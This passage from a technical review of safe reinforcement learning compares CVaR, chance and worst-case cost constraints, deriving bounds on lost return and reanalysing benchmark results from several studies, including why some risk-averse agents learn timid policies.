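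The worst fraction α of episodes contributes α times the CVaR to the average cost, and the remaining episodes can't contribute less than zero. CVaR is therefore at most the average cost divided by α, which here is at most d. So the mixture satisfies the CVaR constraint, and

best CVaR return ≥ αV_E + (1 − α)V_0

The return lost by moving from expected cost to CVaR is then at most (1 − α)(V_E − V_0). If the zero-cost policy earns 90 out of a possible 100, a CVaR constraint at α = 0.05 lowers the best return by at most 9.5. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses the same inequality between CVaR and average cost to show how loosely an expected-cost constraint limits the cost of bad episodes. With an expected-cost limit of 25, the worst 5% of episodes could have an average cost as high as 500.

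For the chance constraint, the agent ignores cost altogether with probability ε and otherwise follows the best worst-case policy. It exceeds the limit in at most a fraction ε of episodes, so

best chance-constrained return ≥ ε × best unconstrained return + (1 − ε) × best worst-case return

This works even if costs can be negative, and it doesn't need a zero-cost policy, only one that never exceeds the limit.

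In the two-step task, the best unconstrained return is 2 and the best worst-case return is 1. The bound for the chance constraint is 2ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + ε, which equals the best return under that constraint. The CVaR bound is much looser. The only zero-cost policy never moves and earns nothing, so at α = 0.05 the bound is 0.05 × 1.95 = 0.0975, whereas the true best return is 1.0475. Every policy that satisfies the worst-case constraint also satisfies the CVaR constraint, which gives a better bound of 1.

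The CVaR bound is loose here because its safe policy is needlessly safe. The agent could make one move in every episode without breaking the limit. More generally, suppose the safe policy's cost never exceeds some level k below d. Setting the cut-off η to k in the CVaR formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev shows that the agent may use a riskier policy in a share

q = α(d − k) / E[max(0, C − k)]

of episodes, where C is the riskier policy's cost, or in all episodes if q comes out above 1. With k = 1 and a risky policy that always moves twice, q is 0.0475, which gives the true best return of 1.0475. With k = 4 and the short path through the maze, where the guard charges 20, the formula gives 1/32, again the right answer. The improvement comes at a price, since one now has to know how far the risky policy's cost tends to exceed k.

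All these guarantees depend on the agent being allowed to randomise. In the two-step task at ε = 0.05, a deterministic agent falls short of the 1.05 that the chance-constraint bound guarantees for an agent that can randomise.

### CVaR as an average under worse odds

There is a second way to define CVaR, which helps explain what happens as α shrinks. Imagine an opponent who can change the probabilities of the outcomes to make the average cost as high as possible, but can't multiply any probability by more than 1/α. The highest average the opponent can reach is the CVaR. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, write this as

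CVaR_α(C) = max E[wC], over weights w between 0 and 1/α with E[w] = 1

where w is the factor applied to each outcome's probability. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives the same definition for rewards, with the opponent trying to make the average as low as possible. The opponent's best plan, which *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) works out, is to multiply the worst fraction α of outcomes by 1/α and the rest by zero. That leaves the average over the worst fraction, as in the original definition.

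The delivery robot's cost is 10 in 90% of shifts and 100 in the other 10%. At α = 0.5, the opponent can double the share of bad shifts to 20%, which raises the average cost from 19 to 28. At α = 0.1, it can make every shift a bad one, which raises the average to 100. Lowering α below 0.1 has no further effect.

At α = 1, the opponent can't change anything. As α approaches zero, the cap on the weights disappears and CVaR approaches the highest possible cost. How much return an agent loses as α falls depends on how rare the bad outcomes are.

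Suppose the robot can either take a route that delivers 100 parcels or stay parked, which delivers none and has no cost. The route usually has no cost either, but occasionally a crowd traps the robot and the cost is 1,000. The cost limit is 25. In all three cases below, the expected-cost constraint allows the robot to take the route every time.

| Shifts with a crowd | Average cost of the route | Its CVaR at α = 0.05 | Shifts on the route under CVaR | Parcels lost under CVaR |
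|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 25 | 500 | 5% | 95 |
| 0.25% | 2.5 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 2 | 100% | 0 |

The worst-case constraint rules out the route in every row, so it loses all 100 parcels each time. The chance constraint at ε = 0.05 loses none, because crowds occur in fewer than one shift in twenty.

In the first row, the CVaR loss is as large as the mixing bound allows, and it grows steadily as α falls. At α = 0.5, the robot has lost 50 parcels. In the last row, it loses nothing until α drops below 0.004, and the entire loss occurs between 0.004 and zero. Someone who tried α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 on that route would conclude that caution doesn't reduce return, and would not expect the loss under the worst-case constraint.

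The opponent can also represent errors in a simulator, so the agent gets some protection against them in exchange for the lost return. A policy that satisfies a CVaR constraint in the simulator also keeps its average cost within the limit in the real world, provided that no episode is more than 1/α times as likely there as in the simulator. At α = 0.05, the simulator can underestimate the probability of a crowd by up to a factor of 20. But it can't leave crowds out, because 20 times a probability of zero is still zero.

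Chow and colleagues prove that this opponent can also work step by step, multiplying the probability of each transition by some factor. The product of these factors along any sequence of events can't exceed 1/α. With α = 0.05, the limit is 20, so the opponent could double the probability of bad luck at four steps (a factor of 16) but not at five (32). Some other robust methods let the worst happen at every step, which Chow and colleagues consider much more conservative.

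The idea of limiting how much can go wrong at once, and measuring how much protection worsens the solution, is older than its use in reinforcement learning. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) made it well known in operations research. The paper studies optimisation problems with uncertain data and lets the user choose how many of the uncertain numbers may take their worst values at the same time. The price of robustness is how much worse the best solution becomes with that protection.

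### Why there is no general formula

Two versions of the delivery route show that the loss cannot be calculated from quantities that are fairly easy to estimate, such as the multiplier or the curve of return against budget.

Two routes each deliver 100 parcels at an average cost of 25, and in either case the robot can stay parked at no cost. On the first route, a crowd traps the robot in 2.5% of shifts at a cost of 1,000, as in the first row of the table. On the second, the cost is 25 in every shift. The routes have the same return-versus-budget curve, with each unit of budget worth four parcels up to a limit of 25. They also have the same multipliers and the same return from the zero-cost policy. Yet at a limit of 25, the CVaR constraint at α = 0.05 takes away 95 parcels on the first route, and the worst-case constraint takes away all 100. Neither constraint takes away any on the second.

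Even on the steady route, a small change in the limit matters, as it did in the two-step task. If the limit is 24.9 instead of 25, the expected-cost agent still delivers 99.6 parcels on average, but the CVaR agent can use the route only in fewer than 5% of shifts, and the worst-case agent can't use it at all.

With non-negative costs and an available zero-cost policy, the loss from CVaR is between zero and (1 − α)(V_E − V_0), and the routes reach both bounds. Narrowing this range requires knowing how cost varies between episodes under the highest-return policies, and how much return is left when the agent avoids high-cost episodes. For most tasks, finding this out is nearly as hard as solving the constrained problem.

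## How much return have trained agents lost in benchmarks?

The measured losses in trained agents vary widely. In one set of ten tasks, agents with a CVaR constraint earned from 67% more to 64% less return than agents with an expected-cost constraint. Some of this spread comes from the tasks, and much of it comes from how well each agent trained. Percentages also depend on where zero lies on the reward scale, as one of the earliest tests shows.

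### A loss of 259%, or of 3%

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC in 2021 on a small navigation task. A simulated robot crosses a flat map to a goal, and each step inside a hazard adds one unit of cost. The cost limit is 15, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. They trained each agent with three random seeds, then ran 100 test episodes per seed.

The expected-cost agent is SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. WCSAC differs mainly in adjusting its multiplier based on an estimate of CVaR instead of average cost. The other agents tested were plain SAC, a random policy, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an expected-cost method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

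| Agent | Average cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Return | Scaled return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 49.1 | 431.6 | −20.10 | 0% |
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 | 100% |
| CPO, expected cost | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 | 99.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, expected cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 | 96.7% |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 | 98.1% |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 | 96.3% |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 | 93.4% |

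The strictest agent earned 0.70 less than SAC-Lagrangian. Dividing by SAC-Lagrangian's 0.27 gives a loss of 259%, which is a silly number. The task deducts 0.2 from the reward at every step, and good agents happen to end up near zero. The last column measures return on a more sensible scale:

scaled return = (return − random policy's return) / (unconstrained agent's return − random policy's return)

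The loss of 0.70 is 3.3% of the 21.07 gap between the random policy and SAC. If both agents reach the goal, 0.70 is the reward lost by taking three or four extra steps. This fits the paths that Yang and colleagues plotted, in which the α = 0.1 agent keeps clear of the hazard while SAC-Lagrangian cuts into it.

The task could hardly have produced a large loss. Even SAC, which ignores cost, averaged a cost of only 21.7 against a limit of 15. The agent that met the CVaR constraint at α = 0.1 earned −0.43, so if no policy can earn more than SAC's 0.97, that constraint lowers the best achievable return by at most 1.40, or 6.6% of the scale. With three seeds and no error bars, the 0.08 difference between SAC-Lagrangian and the α = 0.5 agent could easily be chance.

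### Losses at stricter risk levels

McCarthy and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2025, with ten seeds per agent. Two of their tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium. In PointGoal1, a robot drives to a goal past fixed hazards, and in PointButton1, it has to press the correct button while some obstacles move. Episodes last up to 400 steps, and the cost limit is 10.

In their third task, CityLearn, the agent runs a building for a simulated month of 720 steps. It controls the indoor temperature and a battery, and power cuts happen at random. Return is the negative of the building's demand on the electricity grid. Cost measures how far the temperature strays from the target, and the limit of 720 allows an average of one degree per step.

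The table compares SAC-Lagrangian with WCSAC. The last column is explained below.

| Task and constraint | Return | Average cost | CVaR at the agent's own α | Measured loss | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, expected cost | 35.1 | 15.5 | | | |
| PointGoal1, α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| PointGoal1, α = 0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| PointButton1, expected cost | 14.6 | 19.7 | | | |
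| PointButton1, α = 0.5 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| PointButton1, α = 0.25 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| CityLearn, expected cost | −606 | 773 | | | |
| CityLearn, α = 0.05 | −1,418 | 623 | 700 | 812 | 526 |

The loss grows as α falls. On PointButton1 it is negligible (0.4) at α = 0.5 and nearly a third of the return (4.5) at α = 0.25. If the spreads that McCarthy and colleagues report are standard deviations between seeds, both PointGoal1 losses are more than five standard errors from zero. On PointButton1, the larger loss is about 2.4 standard errors from zero and the smaller is indistinguishable from noise.

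However, the expected-cost agent exceeded its own limit in all three tasks, which probably inflated its return. Choosing randomly between policies gives a rough correction. On PointGoal1, using the expected-cost agent in 48% of episodes and the α = 0.5 agent in the rest lowers the average cost to exactly 10, with a return of 34.4. Compared with this mixture, the CVaR agents lose 0.6 and 2.3 instead of 1.3 and 3.0. The last column of the table gives the same correction for the other tasks. A well-trained expected-cost agent might get a higher return than the mixture at the same cost, so the corrected figures don't isolate the return lost to the constraint either.

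There is also an error in the other direction. WCSAC slightly exceeded its own CVaR limit in three of the four Safety-Gymnasium runs. Its return would probably have been a little lower if it had stayed within the limit.

CityLearn has the largest loss, and the costs suggest that little of it has to do with bad months specifically. The worst 5% of months had costs 11% above the average for the expected-cost agent and 12% above it for the CVaR agent. The CVaR agent lowered the cost of every month by about a fifth, much as an expected-cost agent with a limit of about 640 would. Most of the 812 loss therefore came from holding the building closer to the desired temperature all month, and an expected-cost agent with that limit might have lost about as much.

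The lower return also brought little extra protection during power cuts. The CVaR agent missed the temperature band in 70% of the steps without grid power, compared with 73% for the expected-cost agent, but it left more of the building's energy demand unmet in those steps (66% compared with 61%).

McCarthy and colleagues also trained their own method, ORAC, under the same CVaR constraints. ORAC explores more during training by estimating the value of uncertain actions optimistically. It earned 32.8 on PointGoal1 and 11.2 on PointButton1 at α = 0.25, and −1,299 on CityLearn. Across these three tasks, ORAC recovered between a seventh and a quarter of WCSAC's measured loss. On PointButton1 at α = 0.5, ORAC earned slightly less than WCSAC, 13.9 against 14.2, but only ORAC met the CVaR limit.

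### When the risk-averse agent earns more

In Yang and colleagues' task, the α = 0.9 agent had a return of 0.56, twice that of SAC-Lagrangian, with less than a third of its average cost. The measured loss is negative because SAC-Lagrangian trained badly. SAC-Lagrangian had a looser constraint, under which a return of 0.56 was also possible, so its return was at least 0.29 below the best possible.

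The cost figures suggest that SAC-Lagrangian usually avoided the hazard but occasionally got stuck in it. Its worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 141.8, which accounts for 14.2 of its overall average of 14.3, so the other nine tenths had almost no cost. Unconstrained SAC, which drives straight through the hazard, averaged only 56.5 in its worst tenth. A stuck robot incurs cost and also loses 0.2 of reward per step, so an agent that learns to avoid getting stuck improves on both.

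Keswani and colleagues (2026) provide ten more comparisons, one per task. They tested six algorithms with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. In the six speed tasks, a simulated body runs as fast as it can, and each step above a speed limit adds one unit of cost. The other four are navigation tasks. WCSAC used α = 0.5.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian: return (cost) | WCSAC: return (cost) | Change in return |
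|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 1,707 (13.7) | 2,846 (10.6) | +67% |
| HalfCheetah, speed | 2,777 (7.2) | 2,814 (0.0) | +1% |
| Walker2d, speed | 2,582 (28.2) | 2,705 (29.1) | +5% |
| Swimmer, speed | 14.1 (26.9) | 18.2 (16.3) | +29% |
| Hopper, speed | 935 (18.6) | 1,040 (15.4) | +11% |
| Humanoid, speed | 5,142 (0.3) | 2,995 (7.2) | −42% |
| CarCircle, navigation | 19.6 (29.3) | 17.0 (15.8) | −13% |
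| CarGoal, navigation | 11.9 (17.3) | 10.3 (6.8) | −13% |
| PointCircle, navigation | 71.6 (29.0) | 36.4 (10.7) | −49% |
| PointGoal, navigation | 15.0 (20.0) | 5.5 (3.2) | −64% |

WCSAC got higher returns on five tasks and lower returns on the other five. Only the gains on Ant and Hopper and the losses on Humanoid, PointCircle and PointGoal exceed two standard errors.

Still, the split between speed and navigation tasks makes sense. A runner can stay just under the speed limit and incur no cost, and a budget of 25 allows it only 25 faster steps per episode. The best return under the CVaR constraint should therefore be close to the best return under the expected-cost constraint, so the outcome depends on how well the agents are trained. In the navigation tasks, useful routes pass close to hazards or walls, so a robot that keeps its distance has to give up some return.

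Humanoid is the exception among the speed tasks. WCSAC earned 2,146 less than SAC-Lagrangian there because it learned the task badly, not because of the constraint. SAC-Lagrangian's average cost was 0.25, and CVaR at α = 0.5 is at most twice the average, so its CVaR was at most 0.5, against a limit of 25. SAC-Lagrangian therefore met the constraint that WCSAC was trained to meet.

The same reasoning applies to all six algorithms. Any agent with an average cost of 12.5 or less is certain to meet the CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.5. On six of the ten tasks (Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Humanoid, CarCircle and PointCircle), the agent with the highest return within the expected-cost limit had an average cost that low. Judging by the best agents trained in this study, switching to the CVaR limit would have lost no return on those tasks. Three of these six agents were trained with a CVaR constraint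 and three with an expected-cost constraint.

On CarGoal, the loss would have been at most 7%. On Swimmer, Hopper and PointGoal, the average costs are too high to determine the loss, although the best agent on Hopper missed the threshold by only 0.03.

Return also varied widely with the choice of algorithm in these results. On CarGoal, three expected-cost agents stayed within the limit and earned 11.9, 21.6 and 23.9. WCSAC earned 1.5 less than the lowest of them, a small difference compared with the 12.0 between the lowest and the highest.

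Keswani and colleagues varied α from 1 down to 0.2 in their method, Safe Langevin SAC. Average cost fell as α fell, while return stayed competitive at every α. The agent with α = 1 often stayed near the cost limit or exceeded it. Return should hold up this way on a task where a cautious policy can achieve nearly as much return as a risky one.

A risk-averse agent can also earn more than an expected-cost agent by breaking its CVaR limit. McCarthy and colleagues compared two ways for WCSAC to estimate CVaR, using five seeds and α = 0.5. With WCSAC's usual estimate, the agent earned 16.2 on PointButton1, compared with 14.6 for their expected-cost agent, but its actual CVaR was 25.8 against a limit of 10. With the replacement estimate, which they adopted for their main Safety-Gymnasium and CityLearn tests, CVaR fell to 13.0 and the return fell to 14.6, the same as the expected-cost agent's.

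### A limit that episodes may exceed 2% of the time

Tangri and Calliess (2026) studied a much stricter requirement, that at most 2% of episodes exceed the cost limit. They trained 30 seeds per method on three tasks:

- In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, and cost is the energy its motors use.
- PointGoal is a rebuilt version of the navigation task above, with a limit of 100.
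- In IcyLake, the agent crosses a small grid and incurs one unit of cost for each visit to an icy tile.

The study compared five methods. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a standard algorithm without a constraint. CPO used a cost of one for each episode over the limit and zero for the rest, which turns its expected-cost constraint into a chance constraint. CPPO and CVaR-CPO constrain CVaR at α = 0.02. The study's own method, Canary, enforces its bound based on the mean and variance of cost, which is stricter than CVaR.

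Each cell gives the return and the share of episodes over the limit, averaged over the second half of training.

| Method and constraint | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, none | 1,321 (69%) | 69.0 (51%) | 1.00 (31%) |
| CPO, chance | 203 (3.0%) | 12.1 (6.0%) | 0.96 (4.1%) |
| CPPO, CVaR | 48 (4.8%) | 7.3 (4.5%) | 1.00 (35%) |
| CVaR-CPO, CVaR | 123 (3.8%) | 6.4 (1.5%) | 0.93 (2.0%) |
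| Canary, mean and variance | 81 (0.2%) | 4.0 (1.1%) | 0.67 (1.6%) |

The losses on EcoAnt and PointGoal are far larger than any in the earlier studies. PPO's return on EcoAnt is more than six times that of the best constrained agent. Most of the drop on these two tasks comes from having any of these constraints at all, since going from PPO to CPO accounts for 90% of the total drop from PPO to Canary on EcoAnt and 88% on PointGoal. On IcyLake, by contrast, CPO's return was only 0.04 below PPO's, and nearly four fifths of the total drop occurs between CVaR-CPO and Canary.

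Tangri and Calliess trained no agent with an ordinary expected-cost constraint, so the table doesn't show how much of this loss such a constraint would already cause. On EcoAnt, running faster takes more energy, so even a limit on average energy use would slow the robot. An agent with an average cost of 150 might earn several hundred points or barely more than CPO. The large drop from PPO therefore combines the loss from limiting energy at all with the further loss from limiting it in 98% of episodes.

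The ranking of the constrained agents by return does not show which constraints lose the most return. CPPO earned less than Canary on EcoAnt, 48 against 81, and went over the limit more than twenty times as often, although Canary's constraint is stricter. On IcyLake, CPPO behaved as if it had no constraint. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results, because CPPO was the only method whose settings Tangri and Calliess searched for, and no setting they tried on EcoAnt reduced violations to 2%. CPO earned the most of the constrained agents on EcoAnt and PointGoal, but it exceeded its permitted violation rate on every task, so its returns overstate what it could earn within that limit.

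The fairest comparison in the table is between CVaR-CPO and Canary on PointGoal. Both kept violations within 2% in 87% of seeds, and their average violation rates are close. CVaR-CPO's return was 6.4 and Canary's was 4.0, a difference of only about one standard error. On EcoAnt, Canary committed a tenth of the violations it was allowed, so it lost more return than the constraint required.

### Agents that must never exceed the limit

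Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, handled worst-case constraints by changing the task rather than the learning algorithm. They add the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations. Once the budget is used up, a large fixed penalty replaces the normal reward at every step. With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy with a finite score could never exceed the budget. In practice the penalty is finite, so the guarantee is approximate. They trained five seeds per method, ran 100 test episodes for each, and reported the main comparisons as box plots.

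In the first task, the agent swings a pendulum upright with a cost limit of 30. Sootla and colleagues applied their change to three algorithms, SAC, PPO and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). With the change, all three kept every test episode within the limit, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO sometimes exceeded it. The difference in return between the worst-case and expected-cost versions was smallest for TRPO. Partly for that reason, Sootla and colleagues used only TRPO-type methods in the later tests, so those tests probably understate the loss for other algorithms.

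The worst-case agent did best overall on the double pendulum, where the agent balances two linked poles. The expected-cost agents only had to keep their average cost within the limit, and they did so by pursuing reward aggressively from some starting positions and mostly keeping cost down from others. Both their cost and their return varied widely between episodes.

On a navigation task, the worst-case agent earned a lower average return than the expected-cost agents. Most of its episodes had the same return as those of Lagrangian TRPO, but a few very poor ones lowered the average. In those poor episodes, the agent seems to have put safety ahead of the goal. An agent that tracks its remaining budget has to stop pursuing reward only when the budget runs low, which would produce this pattern. A few episodes still exceeded the limit.

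The size of that loss is hard to interpret, because Sootla and colleagues set the limit to the average cost of TRPO without any constraint. The expected-cost constraint therefore barely restricted the agent, so the comparison is almost between an agent with a worst-case constraint and an unconstrained one. They also tried a CVaR constraint on the worst 1% of episodes in place of the worst-case constraint. It was fairly competitive on the navigation tasks, though a significant number of episodes still exceeded the limit, and it failed on a robot-arm task.

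Another test supports the theory about memory. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from the agent on the double pendulum, it left much of the budget unused and its return dropped. Hiding the budget made little difference on the single pendulum. Test episodes there all began from nearly the same position, so the agent could estimate from the time and its position how much of the budget it had used.

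No number of test episodes can establish a worst-case guarantee. If none of 500 episodes exceeds the limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true violation rate is still 0.6%. The pendulum results are good evidence of a very low violation rate, and the return lost in those tests is the loss for that rate, whatever the constraint is called.

### Why the percentages don't compare

Three of these studies used the point-robot goal task, so their results can be checked against each other. McCarthy and colleagues found that WCSAC at α = 0.5 earned 4% less return than SAC-Lagrangian, while Keswani and colleagues found a 64% loss for the same two methods at the same α. Keswani and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 instead of 10. In their experiment, WCSAC's average cost was only 3.2, so its CVaR was at most 6.4 and it left about three quarters of the permitted risk unused. McCarthy and colleagues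 also shortened the episodes, changed the simulator's time step and replaced the CVaR estimate. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap between the two results.

Even when a loss is measured perfectly, its percentage depends on the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale. CityLearn's return fell from −606 to −1,418, a loss of 134%. If the designers had added 10 points to the reward at every step, every policy would have earned 7,200 points more, because all episodes last 720 steps, and the agents would have had no reason to behave differently. The returns would have been 6,594 and 5,782, a loss of 12%.

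Scaling by a random policy and an unconstrained agent removes this problem, but of the five studies only Yang and colleagues report both. The percentage loss also depends on which policy marks the bottom of the scale. Their random policy performs so badly that every other difference looks small. If the scale began at a slow but competent policy with a return of −1, the strictest agent's loss would be 36% instead of 3.3%. Extra steps to the goal or units of electricity are a safer measure of what an operator gives up.

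Across these studies, the loss seems to depend mainly on the task. Agents under stricter constraints tended to earn less where the actions that bring reward also bring cost, as when a robot drives past hazards or uses energy to run. Agents showed no consistent loss where they could earn nearly all the reward at little cost, as in most of the speed tasks. In the ten-seed navigation tests, agents lost a few percent of their return or less under a mild CVaR constraint (α = 0.5), and clearly more at α = 0.25.

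These losses still don't measure the effect of risk aversion alone. On PointGoal1, moving from the expected-cost agent to the α = 0.25 agent cut the worst quarter's average cost by 66% and the overall average by 75%. The overall average also fell by the larger percentage on PointButton1, and the two fell by about the same percentage on CityLearn. The agents may therefore have lost much of their return by lowering cost in ordinary episodes. Testing this would require comparing the CVaR agent with an expected-cost agent trained under a lower limit, so that their average costs match, which none of the five studies did.

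## Why do some risk-averse agents fail to do the task at all?

An agent can often keep its cost down by avoiding the task, and some risk-averse agents learn to do that. In the guarded maze, an agent that wanders around its starting area never meets the guard and never reaches the target. Its cost is zero, so it satisfies all four constraints. But it could also satisfy them by taking the long path to the target, which is safe and has a cost of 4, below the limit of 5.

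Taking the long path is a cautious optimum, because the agent does the task by a safer route and gives up only the return that the constraint requires. Avoiding both paths is a timid policy, because the agent avoids cost by not doing the task even though a safe way exists. In the version that McCarthy and colleagues used, step penalties are capped at 32 points in total and reaching the target earns 16 points. An agent that arrives therefore earns at least −16, however slow it is, and one that never arrives earns −32 (leaving aside a small bonus described below), so the timid policy loses at least 16 points more than the constraint requires.

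### How often it happened in the maze

McCarthy and colleagues trained each agent with ten seeds for 500,000 steps, with a cost limit of 5 and α = 0.05. SAC-Lagrangian took the short path in every run, which is correct under an expected-cost constraint. The two agents with a CVaR constraint should have learned the long path.

| Guard probability | Agent | Runs that found the long path | Average steps needed | Average in successful runs |
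|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 | 180,000 |
| 0.15 | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| 0.10 | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.10 | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 | 204,000 |

When WCSAC failed, it was too cautious and took neither path, even though McCarthy and colleagues had put a one-point bonus in the upper right corner of the maze to draw agents along the long path. They also tried the CVaR estimate that had kept WCSAC closer to its limits in the navigation tasks, but with it WCSAC never found the long path.

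The published step counts treat each failed run as 500,000 steps. The last column excludes those runs. At a guard probability of 0.15, WCSAC's successful runs took fewer steps than ORAC's, so ORAC's advantage there is that it succeeded more often.

Each setting has only ten runs per agent, so Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, is appropriate. It gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.07 for the differences between WCSAC and ORAC at the two guard probabilities. When the two settings are pooled, WCSAC succeeds in 9 of 20 runs and ORAC in 18 of 20, and the p-value is about 0.006, which is fairly convincing.

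### A cost estimate that never gets corrected

McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long path, though they report no measurement of this. WCSAC trains a neural network, the cost critic, to predict the distribution of future cost after each action. The agent acts on the average of the worst 5% of that distribution. Early in training, the critic has data from few trips, and it has the least data on the worst 5%.

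The predicted CVaR of the long path can exceed the limit even if the critic is accurate, because the prediction is based on the agent's current behaviour and a half-trained agent steers badly. Suppose the guard is present in 10% of episodes, and an agent heading for the long path strays past the guard's post half the time. It meets the guard in 5% of episodes, so its CVaR is 20. Even if it strays in only 4% of episodes, its CVaR is 5.28, still over the limit. The long path satisfies the constraint only for an agent that has already learned to follow it.

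An agent that avoids the long path gets no more practice on it, and the critic gets no more data about it, so the high cost estimate persists. An estimate that is too low gets corrected, because the agent goes where the cost seems low, incurs the real cost and learns from it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) likewise finds that overestimated cost tends to discourage exploration and underestimated cost to encourage it. Overestimates can be useful near real hazards, where they keep the agent from exploring.

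Bad estimates can make agents too bold as well as too timid. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) found that agents in navigation tasks underestimated cost early in training and exceeded their limits. They consider this a bigger obstacle in those tasks than poor exploration.

### Why a rarer guard may make learning harder

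WCSAC succeeded half as often when the guard appeared in 10% of episodes as when it appeared in 15%, even though the short path violates the constraint equally in both cases. The short path's CVaR is 20 at both rates because both exceed 5%.

The difference is how soon the agent learns the true tail cost. At 10%, it meets the guard on average once every ten trips, compared with about once every seven at 15%. Between meetings, the short path seems to have a cost of only 2 and gives more reward than the long one, so the agent practises the short path. By the time it has met the guard often enough to learn the true tail cost, it may have little experience of the long path.

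McCarthy and colleagues did not test any explanation, so this one is a guess. WCSAC's drop from six successes to three could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.37). ORAC's success rate fell as well, which is weak evidence that the effect is real.

### A multiplier that drowns out the reward

An overestimated cost does more damage when the Lagrange multiplier λ is high, because the agent maximises return minus λ times cost. Suppose the long path takes 20 steps and so earns −4, which is 28 points more than wandering. Wandering scores better when λ times the long path's estimated cost exceeds 28. At the true cost of 4, λ must be above 7 for this to happen, but if the agent estimates the cost at 20, any λ above 1.4 is enough.

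Early violations can raise λ above 1.4. McCarthy and colleagues used a step size of 0.0005. Under the standard update rule, an agent with an estimated CVaR of 20 is 15 over its limit, so λ rises by 0.0075 per update. At that rate, it passes 1.4 in fewer than 200 updates.

λ comes down more slowly. Cost can't be negative, so an agent that does nothing is only 5 units under its limit, and λ falls by 0.0025 per update, a third as fast as it rose. With a limit close to zero, it hardly falls at all. Meanwhile the agent gathers little new experience of the long path, so the estimate of 20 may still be there when λ is low again.

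The swings can also be abrupt. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution for λ jumps between zero and its maximum as the average cost crosses the limit, even when the cost estimates are perfect. When the estimates are delayed, λ may be based on a policy the agent no longer uses. The paper adds a quadratic term that makes λ change gradually.

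Agents without risk aversion can collapse too. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that SAC-Lagrangian's return on PointGoal1 fell to about zero when the researchers raised the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003. In another failure, the cost critic's predictions drifted to about −800, although the true values could only lie between 0 and 100, and the return collapsed. McCarthy and colleagues also used a rate of 0.0003, but their SAC-Lagrangian did not collapse on a modified PointGoal1. The higher rate is therefore harmful only in combination with other settings, so this kind of failure is hard to predict.

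### Learning only from the worst episodes

A different problem arises when there is no separate cost and the agent maximises the CVaR of its return, meaning the average return of its worst episodes. The standard method updates the policy from only the worst fraction α of episodes and discards the rest. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), a paper on walking robots, contrasts maximising the CVaR of return with its own approach, which maximises expected return under a CVaR constraint. With a CVaR constraint on cost, the agent still learns about reward from every episode.

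Greenberg and colleagues call the result "blindness to success". In their version of the maze, which subtracts the guard's payment from the return, they trained on batches of 400 episodes with α = 0.05, so each update used only the worst 20.

At first, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long one. The agent learned to avoid the short path, and the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as half by around the 15th batch. But none of these successes was among the worst 20 episodes in a batch, so the agent never learned from them. In most batches, the worst 20 were episodes in which the agent had wandered until time ran out, each with a return of −32. The method weights each episode by how far its return falls below the cut-off for the worst 5%. When all 20 returns are equal, every weight is zero and the agent stops learning.

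| Agent | Average return | CVaR of return, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR method | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR, Greenberg and colleagues' own method, learned the long path. Its caution lowered average return by 2 points, compared with 36 for the timid agent. The timid agent also did much worse than CeSoR on CVaR, the measure it was trained to maximise.

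More training would not have helped. Greenberg and colleagues prove a limit on how likely an agent is to escape when more than a fraction α of its episodes share the same worst return. If a quarter of episodes share it, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the worst 5% of a large batch almost never includes a better episode.

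Under the maze's original scoring, the agent loses no points after its 32nd step, which gives wandering a better CVaR than the short path. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) removed this limit in *Return Capping*, so wandering to the end of an episode earns about −160, far worse than either path. The standard method still never reached the target in any of six seeds, so the scoring alone does not explain the failure.

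The same thing happened in a betting game, where the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. When Mead and colleagues set α at 0.2, the standard method learned to bet nothing, although a policy that places some bets has a better CVaR. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) describes the same blindness in problems where an agent has to choose when to stop.

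### Tightening gradually

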